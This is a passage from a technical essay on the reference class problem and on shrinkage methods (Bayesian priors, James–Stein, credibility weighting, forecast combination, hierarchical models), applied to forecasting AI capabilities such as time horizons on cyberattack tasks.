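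In Thorn's revised method, a large sample from the narrower class outweighs the rate for the broader one. Suppose 20% of ten million Bavarian voters chose the Social Democrats, but 40% of a sample of 1,000 voters from Nuremberg did. Thorn puts the expected rate for Nuremberg between 38.6% and 39.9%. With a sample of only 100, he puts it between 35.7% and 39.4%. This answers the complaint that he neglected the sample. However, he still compares Nuremberg with arbitrary subsets of Bavarian voters, and a city's politics may differ from the region's for good reasons.

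### Letting real variation set the weight

Wallmann's solution is Bayesian. Before looking at the narrow data, the forecaster assigns a prior probability to each possible rate for the narrow class, based on how much the rates of comparable subclasses usually differ from the broad rate. She then multiplies each prior probability by the chance that such a rate would have produced the narrow data, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Her forecast for the individual is the average of the possible rates, weighted by these new probabilities.

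The arithmetic is simple if the prior is a beta distribution, a standard family of curves for an unknown rate. Beta(a, b) has an average of a/(a + b) and counts for as much as a + b earlier observations, of which a had the trait. After n new observations, k of them with the trait, the average becomes

(a + k) / (a + b + n)

Suppose the broad rate is 0.25, and 8 of 16 sampled members of the narrow class have the trait. If rates vary a lot across comparable classes, Beta(3, 9) is a reasonable prior, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.12. The forecast is then 11/28, or 0.39. If rates hardly vary, Beta(300, 900) has the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.0125, and the forecast is 308/1,216, or 0.25.

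Two forecasters could therefore agree on the broad rate and on all 16 cases but give very different answers because they disagree about how much real subclasses vary. The forecaster with the tight prior attributes the sample's high rate mostly to luck. That is somewhat implausible but not absurd, since a true rate of 0.25 would produce eight or more out of 16 about 3% of the time. Her prior has about the same spread as the rates in random groups of 1,200 people. Thorn's counting would give a similar prior for a narrow class of that size if the broad class were much larger.

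With larger samples the broad rate loses influence, but how quickly depends on the spread.

| Prior | Standard deviation of comparable classes | Forecast after 8 of 16 | Forecast after 80 of 160 | Forecast after 800 of 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(3, 9) | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Beta(30, 90) | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Beta(300, 900) | 0.0125 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.39 |

Sixteen cases move the forecast to 0.39 when the standard deviation is 0.12, but the same shift takes 1,600 cases when the standard deviation is about a tenth as large. The method also avoids the sudden jumps in Kyburg and Teng's rules. For example, if the broad rate falls from 0.20 to 0.19 and the prior keeps the same strength, the forecast falls by less than 0.01.

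Wallmann adds a principle that data about the narrow class should get more weight than expectations drawn from the broad one. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because it gives the sample a weight of n/(n + a + b). For 16 cases, that weight is 57% with a Beta(3, 9) prior but only 1.3% with a Beta(300, 900) prior. Someone with good evidence that comparable classes hardly vary would have no reason to follow the principle.

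### Does the narrowest-class rule contradict itself?

Williamson (2022), in *Direct Inference and Probabilistic Accounts of Induction*, argues that the rule of using the narrowest class with a known frequency is inconsistent with ordinary Bayesian reasoning. Suppose a forecaster knows that 17% of 21-year-olds develop a cough within a year, and that 97% of 21-year-olds with tuberculosis do. Cheesewright is 21. If she knows nothing about his health, the rule gives him a probability of 0.17. If she learns that he has tuberculosis, it gives 0.97. If she learns that he doesn't, the narrowest class for which she has a figure is still that of all 21-year-olds, so it gives 0.17 again. But her forecast before she learns anything should be an average of the other two, weighted by the probability s that he has tuberculosis:

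0.17 = 0.97s + 0.17(1 − s)

This is true only if s is zero. In other words, the rule would make her certain that Cheesewright doesn't have tuberculosis.

The obvious repair is to lower the forecast for a Cheesewright without tuberculosis. If people with tuberculosis are more likely than average to have a cough, people without it must be slightly less likely. If 1% of 21-year-olds had tuberculosis, the rate among the rest would be 16.2%. Williamson replies that this would let a "mischief maker" undermine the rule whenever anyone used it. The mischief maker only has to point out, truthfully, that some factor makes coughs more likely and that Cheesewright lacks it. The forecaster then knows that Cheesewright's probability of a cough is below 17%, but not by how much.

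Williamson thinks it would be no better for the forecaster to change the forecast she makes when she knows nothing about Cheesewright's health. The mischief maker could tell her that 35% of 21-year-olds with COVID-19 develop a cough, and she would have to give up her forecast of 0.17 without any idea whether Cheesewright has COVID-19. Reference class theories usually ignore statistics about a class when nobody knows whether the individual belongs to it. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* gives the example of a bird named Tweety, for whom these theories typically disregard statistics about moody magpies because nobody knows whether Tweety is moody.

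A Bayesian can take account of everything the mischief maker mentions by averaging over the conditions Cheesewright might have. Williamson objects that the average then depends on her prior and need not be near 0.17. He would drop the Bayesian requirement that a person's conditional beliefs all come from a single prior. People would instead match their beliefs to the frequencies their evidence supports, and stay as noncommittal as that evidence allows. But this can move their beliefs away from the best estimate. Wallmann describes a case in which the best estimate is 0.25 and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 0.4. Williamson's approach gives 0.4, because that is the value in the interval closest to 0.5.

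The contradiction is a serious problem for anyone who thinks a class frequency alone determines what to believe. It matters less to a forecaster who uses the frequency as a starting point and adjusts it, since ruling out tuberculosis moved Cheesewright's probability by less than one point. Wallmann and James Hawthorne had identified the contradiction earlier, and neither is worried by it.

### Classes that only partly overlap

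Reichenbach thought that probability theory could not help when classes overlap, as in Venn's Madeira example, and that the forecaster should gather data on people who belong to both classes. Kyburg and Teng recommend using the smallest range that covers the figures for both classes.

Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem*, thinks it is often possible to do better. His example is Robert, who lives in a south-facing apartment on the third floor. Among residents of south-facing apartments 60% own cars, and among third-floor residents 40% do. Thorn pairs every member of the first group with every member of the second, and keeps the pairs in which both people own cars or neither does. One of these pairs is Robert with himself. Thorn counts the set of pairs as a narrower class than either group, and the share of car owners in it follows from the two rates a and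 b:

ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

For Robert this is 0.24/0.48, or 0.5, while Kyburg and Teng would only say that his probability is between 0.4 and 0.6. If the rates were 0.6 and 0.7, they would put it between 0.6 and 0.7, but Thorn's formula gives 0.78. Thorn finds the higher figure plausible because two separate reasons to expect a car should be stronger than one.

Thorn doesn't claim to know how many south-facing third-floor residents own cars, and admits that the true share may be very different. A referee pointed out that he could just as well have used triples instead of pairs, with one person from the first group and two from the second. With rates of 0.75 and 0.25, pairs give 0.5 but triples give 0.25. Thorn answers that even narrower sets restore the first result, provided the number of people in a combination is limited. He offers an indirect argument for such a limit but knows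 of no direct and compelling one.

A bigger weakness is that the formula leaves out the rate for the whole building. Suppose 90% of all residents own cars. Rates of 60% and 70% are both below that, so each fact about Robert makes him less likely to own a car, and the two together should lower the probability further than either does alone. If they are independent evidence, his probability is 28% rather than 78%.

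Pollock's formula does include an overall rate u:

ab(1 − u) / (u(1 − a − b) + ab)

Pollock's answer agrees with Thorn's when u is 0.5. Thorn objects that Pollock takes u to be the rate among all objects of any kind, which is close to 0 or 1 for most traits. If a and b are both 0.5 and u is 0.01, Pollock's answer is 0.99. A forecaster can avoid this problem by taking u from a sensible broad class, such as the residents of the building.

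### How much do real classes vary?

Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist accounts of probability have their own forms of the reference class problem. People often think the problem affects only frequentists, who define a probability as a frequency in some class. In Hájek's view, the accounts that avoid it do so by being uninformative. According to Williamson, for example, a strict subjectivist may hold any degree of belief about Cheesewright's cough, even after seeing the sample of 21-year-olds. The logical theory of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap allows anything from 0.17 to 0.5.

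A forecaster who adopts Wallmann's solution must still choose a class, because she has to decide which subclasses are comparable before she can say how much their rates vary. Wallmann suggests that researchers could estimate this variation by sampling the direct inferences people actually make and recording how the rates in their subclasses vary. Or they could assume some reasonable properties, such as that subclasses match the broad rate on average. He leaves the details to later research.

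Neither suggestion removes the need for judgment. Smoking may vary more between occupations than between ages, and someone has to decide which spread applies to Roland. A survey of classes in use could also exaggerate the spread, if people mostly remember and publish the subclasses that turned out to differ. A forecaster with results for several narrow classes can estimate the spread from her own data (a later section explains how), but with only three or four sparse classes the estimate will be very uncertain.

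## Weighting the two estimates by shrinkage

Wallmann's Bayesian method works for yes-or-no traits such as smoking. AI forecasters more often predict quantities, such as a test score or a time horizon, and for these a short formula gives the weight to put on the narrow average. This is called shrinkage because it pulls the noisy narrow average part of the way toward the steadier broad trend.

### Deriving the weight

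Suppose for now that the forecaster knows the broad trend exactly. Let δ be the gap between the trend and the true average of the narrow class. The between-class variation, τ, is the standard deviation of these gaps across comparable narrow classes. The within-class variation, σ, is the standard deviation of individual models around their own class's average.

The forecaster can't see δ. She sees x, the average gap between the trend and her n analogues, which differs from δ by luck with a variance of σ²/n. She estimates δ as wx. Setting w to 0 means using the trend alone, and setting it to 1 means taking the analogues at face value. Her error is

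wx − δ = w(x − δ) − (1 − w)δ

If the gaps average zero across classes and the luck is unrelated to them, her expected squared error is

w²σ²/n + (1 − w)²τ²

The first term comes from noise in the analogues and the second from the misfit of the trend. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* derives the same weight from Bayes' rule by assuming that both the gaps and the luck are normally distributed. The derivation above needs only their variances.

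With this weight, the expected squared error is wσ²/n, which also equals (1 − w)τ². Since w lies between 0 and 1, this is lower than both the error of the raw narrow average (σ²/n) and the error of the raw trend (τ²). This holds only if she has the right τ and σ.

If she has to choose one of the two raw estimates, the narrow average is better only when σ²/n is less than τ², or in other words when

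n > σ²/τ²

This break-even number isn't a cutoff for the weighted estimate, because w rises smoothly with n and passes one half at the break-even point.

### An example in doublings

Time horizons have grown exponentially, so doublings are a convenient unit for measuring gaps from the trend. A model with four times the horizon that the trend gives for its release date is 2 doublings above the trend. Suppose, again with invented figures, that three analogues on cyberattack tasks are 0.5, 2 and 3.5 doublings above the trend for all software tasks. Their average is 2 doublings above the trend, or four times the trend. Averaging the horizons instead would give 5.6 times the trend, because the best model, at 11.3 times, would pull the average up.

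Suppose also that τ is 1 doubling and σ is 1.5. The narrow average then has a variance of 2.25/3 = 0.75, so w is 1/1.75, or 0.57. The estimate is 1.14 doublings above the trend, or about 2.2 times the trend value. If the trend gives a horizon of 10 hours, the forecaster expects about 22 hours for models like the new one, compared with 40 hours from the analogues alone.

The answer depends heavily on τ, as the table shows. The last four columns give expected squared errors.

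| τ | Weight on analogues | Estimate | Trend alone | Analogues alone | Even split | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.11 | +0.21 | 0.09 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.57 | +1.14 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.84 | +1.68 | 4.00 | 0.75 | 1.19 | 0.63 |

If τ is 0.3, domains hardly differ from the trend and the three good results are mostly luck. She would need more than 25 analogues for their raw average to be a better estimate than the trend. If τ is 1, the break-even number is 2.25, so three analogues are just enough, and if τ is 2, a single analogue is enough.

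A bad guess at τ can make the weighted estimate much worse than the better of the two raw ones. If the forecaster assumes τ is 2 when it is actually 0.3, her expected squared error is 0.53, about six times what she would get from the trend alone. If she assumes 0.3 when it is actually 2, the error is 3.2, about four times what she would get from the analogues alone.

She can't learn much about τ from a single narrow class. If the gaps and the luck follow bell curves, an average of +2 is only about three times as likely when τ is 2 as when it is 0.3. If she had thought the three values in the table equally likely beforehand, she could weight each of the three estimates by how likely the result is under its value of τ. The weighted average is +1.25.

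Correlated analogues should get less weight. With a correlation of 0.5, the three count as only 1.5 independent models, so their weight drops to 0.40 and the estimate to +0.8. Because 1.5 is below the break-even number, which is still 2.25, the trend alone would now be a better estimate than the analogues alone.

### When the trend is uncertain

Forecasters never know the trend exactly. If it has a standard error of s, and its error is independent of the luck in the analogues, its expected squared error rises from τ² to τ² + s². The weight on the narrow average becomes

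w = (τ² + s²) / (τ² + s² + σ²/n)

If the trend is well estimated, its standard error, s, has little effect on the weight. In the example with a τ of 1, an s of 0.3 doublings raises the weight from 0.57 to 0.59. If the forecaster has to extrapolate far ahead and s is 1, the weight is 0.73.

The developer that promised extra security above 65% can use the same formula to combine the trend's 50% with the analogues' 70%. If scores in cyber and other domains typically differ from the trend by 12 points, the expected squared error is 153 for the trend and 108 for the analogues. The weight on the analogues, w, is then 153/(153 + 108), or 0.59, and the forecast is about 62%. Its expected squared error is 63, only slightly lower than the 65 from the half-and-half average.

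The formula assumes that the two errors are independent, which is false if the analogues are among the forty models used to fit the trend line. An analogue that scored high by luck would then raise both estimates. She can avoid this by refitting the trend without the analogues, although a fault in a test used on both groups would still affect both estimates.

### The range for a single new model

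The +1.14 is an estimate for the average of models like the new one. It has a standard deviation of √0.43, or about 0.65 doublings. The new model will also differ from that average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Together they give

√(0.43 + 2.25) ≈ 1.64 doublings

If the trend is at 10 hours and the errors follow a bell curve, the middle 80% of the forecast runs from about 5 to 94 hours. The new model has roughly a one-in-four chance of falling below the trend.

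More analogues would narrow this range only slightly, because they improve the estimate of the class average but don't reduce the differences between the models in the class. The standard deviation is 1.80 with no analogues, 1.64 with three and 1.5 with an unlimited number. To narrow the range further, she would have to explain why the models differ, for instance by their size or testing budgets.

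The three analogues still affect the chance of an extreme result. Based on the trend alone, the new model has a 13% chance of reaching four times the trend horizon. Adding the three analogues raises that chance to 30%, and it would be 50% if she used their average without shrinking it toward the trend.

### Stein's result

Using the weight formula on one class requires a value of τ from somewhere else. In 1955 the statistician Charles Stein proved something that suggests a way around this when there are several classes. Suppose N unknown quantities each have one measurement, z, with a bell-shaped error of variance 1. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement. In 1961 Willard James and Stein proposed multiplying every measurement by

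1 − (N − 2)/S

where S is the sum of the squared measurements. They proved that if N is at least three, this gives a lower expected total squared error than the raw measurements, whatever the true values are.

The result seemed paradoxical because the quantities can be unrelated. It holds because measurement error makes a set of measurements more spread out than the true values. If the true values have variance A around zero, their squares add up to NA on average, while the squares of the measurements add up to N(A + 1). Shrinking removes some of the excess. If A were known, the best weight would be A/(A + 1), or 1 − 1/(A + 1), and (N − 2)/S equals 1/(A + 1) on average. The James–Stein estimator is therefore the weight formula with τ² estimated from the measurements.

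Shrinkage reduces the expected total error by (N − 2)² times the average of 1/S. This reduction is always positive, but it is close to zero when the true values lie far from the centre. A forecaster could therefore shrink cyber horizons toward any number without raising the expected total error, but she would gain little unless the number was a good guess.

She needs at least three classes if she fixes the centre in advance, for example at a trend fitted to other models. She needs at least four if the centre is the average of the same N measurements, and at least five if it is a line with its own slope fitted to them. Efron (2023), in *Machine learning and the James–Stein estimator*, says that attempts to extend the theorem to other kinds of data, or other measures of error, gave encouraging results for large samples but no comparable guarantee for small ones.

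Even when the theorem applies, the gain is modest if there are only a few classes. *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression* gives the expected total error when the forecaster estimates both the centre and the spread. With 20 quantities and an A of 1, it is 11.5, compared with 20 for the raw measurements and 10 for someone who knows the true centre and spread. With four quantities and the same A, it is 3.5, compared with 4 for the raw measurements and 2 for someone who knows the true centre and spread, so the forecaster gets only a quarter of the possible reduction in error.

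An uncertain τ should also widen the forecast, especially when the narrow average is far from the trend. Suppose she had estimated τ from five other classes and gotten 1. A correction in *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* would raise the standard deviation for the class average from 0.65 to 0.96 doublings, and for a single new model from 1.64 to 1.78.

The same chapter has a medical example of shrinking toward a trend line. Doctors measured the kidney function of 157 healthy volunteers, and the scores fell with age. The only 55-year-old scored −0.01, but the line gives −1.46 at that age. The James–Stein estimate of this volunteer's true function is about −0.45. But for a new 55-year-old who wants to donate a kidney, the chapter says most statisticians would use the line's −1.46. There is no reason to expect the donor to share whatever else made the volunteer unusual. Similarly,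 three cyber analogues are evidence about a new model only to the extent that it shares what set them apart from the trend.

### Efron and Morris's baseball test

Many statisticians doubted that the improvement would matter in practice. John Tukey told a meeting in 1972 that it would not exceed ten percent. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tested the method on 18 major-league baseball players. They used each player's 45 attempts at bat early in the 1970 season to predict his batting average, the share of attempts that produce a hit, over the rest of the season. They included Roberto Clemente, an exceptionally good hitter, as a hard case.

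They rescaled the averages so that each had a variance of about 1, then shrank them toward the group average. The estimated weight on a player's own record was only 0.21. Clemente's early average of .400 became a forecast of .290, and the lowest average, .156, became .239. On the rescaled averages, the total squared error was 17.56 for the raw records and 5.01 for the shrunken forecasts, about 71% less. The shrunken forecast was closer for 15 of the 18 players.

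Baseball suits shrinkage unusually well because the players all do the same job under the same rules, and luck accounts for much of the difference between records as short as 45 attempts. Efron and Morris also used the same number of attempts for every player, whereas an AI forecaster will have more results in some domains than in others.

They applied shrinkage to unequal samples in a second example, on rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest measured rate was 29% above its expected rate, but its standard error was 30 percentage points. The next city was 21% above, with a standard error of only 4 points. Shrinkage lowered the first city's estimate to 3.5% above expectation and the second's to 19%, which reversed their order. A forecaster who ranks domains by their raw averages risks the same mistake, since the domains with the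 fewest models tend to appear at the top and the bottom.

### The insurance version

Insurers also have to set a price for a customer who has too short a record to judge alone and belongs to a class that fits loosely. American insurers dealt with this by averaging the customer's own losses with the rate for the class, and called the weight on the customer's record its credibility. Buhlmann (1965), in *Experience Rating and Credibility*, derived the weight for n years of records:

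n / (n + k)

where k is the average variance within a customer's record divided by the variance between customers' true averages. In the notation used here k is σ²/τ², and multiplying the top and bottom of the earlier formula by n/τ² gives exactly this one. In the doublings example k is 2.25, so three analogues get 3/5.25, or 0.57. Wallmann's beta distributions follow the same rule, with k equal to a + b.

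In the insurance version, k is the number of analogues at which the narrow estimate breaks even with the broad trend, meaning that the two predict equally well. For the baseball players, a weight of 0.21 after 45 attempts implies a k of about 170, so a player would need about 170 attempts before his own record predicted his later average better than the group's average did.

Some American insurers instead gave the customer's own record full weight once the volume of data passed a set level. Under Buhlmann's formula, that weight approaches 1 as data accumulates but never reaches it. His proof doesn't assume any particular distribution, but it shows only that the estimate is the best among those that equal a fixed number plus a multiple of the customer's average.

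Buhlmann thought that low squared error was not a sufficient reason to use such estimates. His other reason was that premiums should match claims within every group of customers with the same record. Similarly, a forecaster should be right on average over all the occasions when three analogues average +2. If τ is 1 and σ is 1.5, and bell curves are a fair description, the true class averages on those occasions will average +1.14. Someone who forecasts +2 each time will be too high by 0.86 doublings on average.

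### Exceptional cases

Stein's theorem is about total error, which may not matter to a developer with one new model. It matters more whether shrinkage will hide an unusually dangerous model.

Shrinkage does worst on outliers. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* reports a thousand simulated trials with ten quantities, nine between −0.81 and 1.89 and one at 4. Shrinkage lowered the average total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13 and improved the estimates of all nine ordinary quantities, but it raised the outlier's average squared error from 1.08 to 2.04.

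Clemente was such a case. He batted .346 over the rest of the 1970 season, so his shrunken forecast of .290 was too low by about as much as his raw .400 was too high. *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression* reports a separate simulation that gave each player 90 attempts, in which all one thousand of Clemente's shrunken estimates were below his true average. It notes that he could fairly have objected if a team had used them to set his salary.

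Efron and Morris responded by limiting how far shrinkage can move an estimate. Their limited-translation estimators apply Stein's rule but never move a result more than a set number of standard errors from the raw figure. With a limit of 0.68 standard errors, Clemente's forecast became .351, very close to the true value. In the worst case, Stein's rule can give a single player an expected squared error of 4.60, compared with 1 for his raw record. The limit cuts this to 1.52 and keeps 80% of the expected savings in total error.

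Limiting how far shrinkage can move an estimate can also preserve the effect of bad luck. Thurman Munson started the season at .178 and then hit .316. The plain Stein forecast was .244 and the limited one was .218, so the limit increased the largest error in the test.

In the doublings example, the narrow average has a standard error of 0.87. A limit of one standard error changes nothing when τ is 1, because the estimate moves by only 0.86. If the forecaster assumed a τ of 0.3, the limit would hold her estimate at +1.13 instead of letting it fall to +0.21. This would protect her if she had badly underestimated how much domains differ, but it would leave her forecast too high if the analogues' average was high by chance.

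The forecaster can protect herself better by using what she knows about the case. Any baseball fan in 1970 knew that Clemente had been among the best hitters for years, and would not have pooled him with 17 ordinary players. An AI developer that has trained its new model specifically to find software flaws has the same kind of knowledge. It can compare the model with others that had such training, or raise the centre toward which it shrinks its estimate. Either way, its reason should be one it could have given before seeing the analogues' scores.

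### The forecast combination puzzle

Economic forecasters have estimated weights from past data since the 1960s, with discouraging results. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of this research, reports that a plain average of the available forecasts often beats more sophisticated weighting. The economists James Stock and Mark Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004.

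The usual explanation is that estimating the weights adds error. *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Smith and Wallis, 2009) supports this with simulations and a reanalysis of Stock and Watson's data. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) notes that the estimated weight can be further from the best weight than an even split is.

Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, worked out the cost for two forecasts. If the estimated weight is independent of the forecasts, it adds

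Var(w) × Var(y₁ − y₂)

to the variance of the combination, where y₁ and y₂ are the two forecasts. An even split has no such cost, but it does have a cost for using the wrong weight, which is the squared distance between one half and the best weight, multiplied by the same Var(y₁ − y₂). So if the estimated weight is right on average, it beats an even split only when its standard deviation is smaller than that distance.

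In the doublings example with a τ of 1, the best weight is 0.57, so the forecaster would have to estimate it with a standard deviation below 0.07 to beat an even split. She can't do that with only a few classes. If the standard deviation were 0.3, her expected squared error would be 0.59, compared with 0.44 for an even split.

The independence assumption is also favorable to her. If she estimates τ from the same analogues that supply the narrow average, results that are high by chance raise both the average and the weight she puts on it. Claeskens and colleagues show that a combination can then be biased even if both forecasts are unbiased.

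*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Frazier, Covey and colleagues, 2023) attributes more of the puzzle to how researchers compare the methods. Researchers usually fit the forecasting models first and the weights afterwards, which leaves the standard tests with little power to detect that one set of weights is better. In one simulation the best weight was 0.25, yet with fewer than 1,000 observations the tests detected its advantage over an even split less than half the time. Fitting the models and weights together, where feasible, removes the problem. This weakens the case that equal weights are truly better, but it doesn't help a forecaster with three analogues find better weights.

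Equal weights can also lose clearly when one forecast is much better than the other. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) combined two such weather forecasts and found that equal weights did worse than most of the alternatives, even though it had only 19 past forecasts with known outcomes to learn from, a sample small enough that it might be expected to favor a plain average. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) defends equal performance as a plausible default when nobody knows which forecast is better, but in the weather study this was known.

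The weight formula shows roughly when the default even split stops working. If the two errors are independent, an even split beats both raw estimates as long as neither one's expected squared error is more than three times the other's. With three independent analogues and a σ of 1.5, this condition holds for every τ from 0.5 to 1.5 doublings. The trend alone would be better than an even split at a τ of 0.3, as would the analogues alone at a τ of 2.

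More elaborate methods try to learn the weights from other data. *The Simulacrum* (2026) trains a neural network on simulated series whose true weights are known, so that it can estimate the weights for real series. For this to work on AI capabilities, the simulations would have to resemble real progress, including how much domains differ, which the forecaster doesn't know.

*Forecast combinations* recommends a simple average when past data are scarce or relationships are changing, and both conditions usually hold for AI capabilities. A forecaster with three or four analogues should therefore start by weighting the two estimates equally, which gives +1 in the doublings example, or twice the trend. She should depart from equal weights only if she has evidence from other domains that τ is very small or very large. She should settle the weight, like the list of classes, before she looks up the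 analogues' scores.

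## Building a hierarchical model across model families and skills

Results from one narrow class are weak evidence about τ, so a forecaster has to learn it from other classes. A hierarchical model does this by estimating many narrow classes together. It treats their true averages as draws from a common distribution with standard deviation τ, and estimates τ from how far apart the classes are. The estimate for each class then also uses results from the other classes, and relies on them more if the class has few results of its own. Statisticians call this partial pooling, as opposed to merging all the classes or keeping them all separate.

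### The equations

Suppose a forecaster has the time horizons of many AI models on several skills, such as programming, mathematics and cyberattack. The AI models belong to families, each a line of related models from one developer. Let y be the base-2 logarithm of one horizon, so that adding 1 to y means one doubling. A simple hierarchical model has four lines, in which the sign ~ means "is a draw from":

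y = m + a + b + e

a ~ Normal(0, τ_F²)

b ~ Normal(0, τ_S²)

e ~ Normal(0, σ²)

In words:

- A result equals the general trend m for the AI model's release date, plus an effect a for its family, an effect b for the skill, and a residual e.
- Family effects follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation τ_F. If τ_F is small, every family stays close to the trend.
- Skill effects follow their own bell curve, with standard deviation τ_S.
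- The residual is whatever remains after the trend, family and skill, and σ is its standard deviation.

The forecaster estimates the three standard deviations, the trend and the effects together from all the results, so she doesn't have to supply the standard deviations herself.

To forecast how a new AI model will do on a skill, the forecaster adds the model family's and the skill's offsets to the overall trend. If the trend gives 10 hours, the family is 0.4 doublings above the trend and cyberattack tasks are 0.6 below it, the forecast is 0.2 doublings below the trend, or about 8.7 hours. She can make this forecast even if no model from that family has been tested on cyberattack tasks. This gives her an answer to Venn's problem of the consumptive Englishman, where two classes overlap and nobody has data on people in both.

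Adding a family effect to a skill effect assumes that a family's lead is the same on every skill. A forecaster who doubts this can add interactions, which are separate effects for each combination of family and skill. The spread of these interactions measures how far off simple addition usually is, but estimating it requires several combinations that each have more than one tested model.

Partial pooling relies more on a family's own average when more of its models have been tested. If we ignore skills and assume that σ is 1 doubling and τ_F is 0.5, the shrinkage formula gives a family with n tested models a weight of n/(n + 4) on its own average.

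| Models tested | Weight on the family's own data | Estimate if they average +1.2 | Standard deviation for the family's next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.71 | +0.86 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 0.56 | +0.67 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 0.33 | +0.40 | 1.08 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 (no data) | 1.12 |

With partial pooling, a family whose two tested models average 1.2 above the trend gets an estimate 0.4 above it, and a family with no tested models gets the trend itself. For the next model in the two-model family, the expected squared error is 1.17 with partial pooling, 1.25 with the trend alone and 1.50 with the family's own average. With these values, partial pooling improves only slightly on the trend but more on the family's own average, which relies on just two results.

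### Which groups to nest and which to cross

Groups are nested if each smaller group belongs to only one larger group, as each AI model belongs to one family and each question to one benchmark. They are crossed if members of one kind of group appear with many members of another, as when several model families are tested on several skills. *DEPART* (2026), which studies how accuracy varies between languages, crosses AI models, benchmarks and languages. Many combinations of language and benchmark have only one trial, which is part of its case for a hierarchical model.

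Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) demonstrate HiBayES, AISI's framework for analysing evaluations, by comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on two coding benchmarks and two reasoning benchmarks. They nest the benchmarks inside domains and the domains inside AI models, so each AI model has its own benchmark effects. This works for comparing two tested models, but it would be a poor design for forecasting a third. Both models scored far lower on the coding benchmark DS-1000 than on the reasoning benchmark BoolQ, and the equations have no shared term for that difference in difficulty. A forecaster needs crossed benchmark effects, so that every AI model's results help to estimate how hard each benchmark is.

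Crossing works only if the groups overlap. Suppose one developer publishes only cyber results, another publishes only biology results, and no AI model has taken both tests. A high cyber score could then result from a strong developer or an easy test, and more data of the same kind would never separate the two. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which fits a joint hierarchical model to nine benchmarks, points out that priors can still produce estimates in such cases. Those estimates would reflect the forecaster's assumptions rather than the data.

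The same work separates ability that should persist on new benchmarks from ability specific to one benchmark. Adding tasks to a benchmark reduces only the noise from the choice of tasks. A forecaster who tests three analogues on twice as many cyber tasks will therefore measure those three more precisely, but her sample will still contain only three analogues.

Past results can suggest which groups matter most. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues ran AI agents more than 25,000 times on scientific tasks. In their statistical model, the AI models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, and the task environment and its scope for 30.1%. The scaffold, meaning the software that prompts an AI model and runs its tools, accounted for only 1.5%. But the study covered three AI models and two scaffolds,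 too few to conclude that scaffolds rarely matter.

### The scale

Adding effects in percentage points can produce forecasts above 100%. Suppose the trend gives 70%, a family usually scores 15 points above it, and AI models in general score 20 points above it on some skill. Adding these gives 105%. Forecasters avoid this by adding effects on the logit scale, ln(p/(1 − p)). An increase of 1 on this scale raises 50% to 73%, but 90% only to 96%. In the example, the family's usual 85% and the skill's usual 90% combine to 96%. Pollock's formula for overlapping classes gives the same answer if the overall rate is 70%, because it is equivalent to the hierarchical model on the logit scale without interaction or shrinkage.

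Scores of 0% and 100% have no finite logit, so a forecaster should model the counts of successes and failures instead of the percentage. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the Zero Energy network then count as a few failed attempts rather than a success rate of exactly zero.

Repeated attempts at one task also add less information than they seem to. Luettgau and colleagues analysed four AI models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, with ten attempts per task. On most tasks the success rate was either 0 or 1. A beta-binomial distribution, which gives each task its own success rate, fitted these results better than a binomial distribution. The researchers recommend the beta-binomial for agent tests in general.

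### A prior for τ when there are few families

Data from dozens of families would determine τ fairly well, but only a handful of developers build frontier models. Suppose σ is 1, and four families with two tested models each average +1.2, +0.3, −0.4 and −1.1 doublings from the trend. The best-fitting τ is about 0.5, but these averages are only 1.2 times as likely under τ = 0.5 as under τ = 0, and only 1.5 times as likely as under τ = 1. Yet the strongest family's own data would get no weight if τ were 0 and a weight of 0.67 if τ were 1.

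The prior therefore has a large influence. Luettgau and colleagues use half-normal priors (the right half of a bell curve centred on zero) with scales from 0.1 to 1 logits. A scale of 0.1 puts about 95% of the probability on values of τ below 0.2. They used this scale for the spread between domains, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, a gap of 1.8 logits, so the prior was much too narrow. It did little harm because thousands of answers outweighed it.

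With three analogues, the same prior could decide the forecast. If σ is 1 logit, their average gets a weight of 3% when τ is 0.1 and 71% when τ is 0.9, and the coding and reasoning scores suggest a τ of roughly 0.9. A forecaster can catch this kind of error by simulating results from the priors before fitting anything, which Luettgau and colleagues call a prior predictive check. The prior is too narrow if the simulated families all score within a few points of each other but real families have differed by 30 points on other skills.

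### Heavy tails for exceptional families

Bell curves make extreme values very rare, so a hierarchical model built on them treats a family's extreme average as mostly luck. If two models from a family averaged +4 doublings, the model in the example above would still multiply that by a third, giving an estimate of +1.3. One remedy is to draw the family effects from a Student t distribution, which resembles a bell curve but has heavier tails. With three degrees of freedom and the same scale of 0.5, it raises the estimate to +3.4. Estimates for more ordinary families hardly change. For example, a family averaging +1.2 would get +0.5 instead of +0.4. The limited-translation estimators that reduced the shrinkage of Roberto Clemente's batting average have a similar effect.

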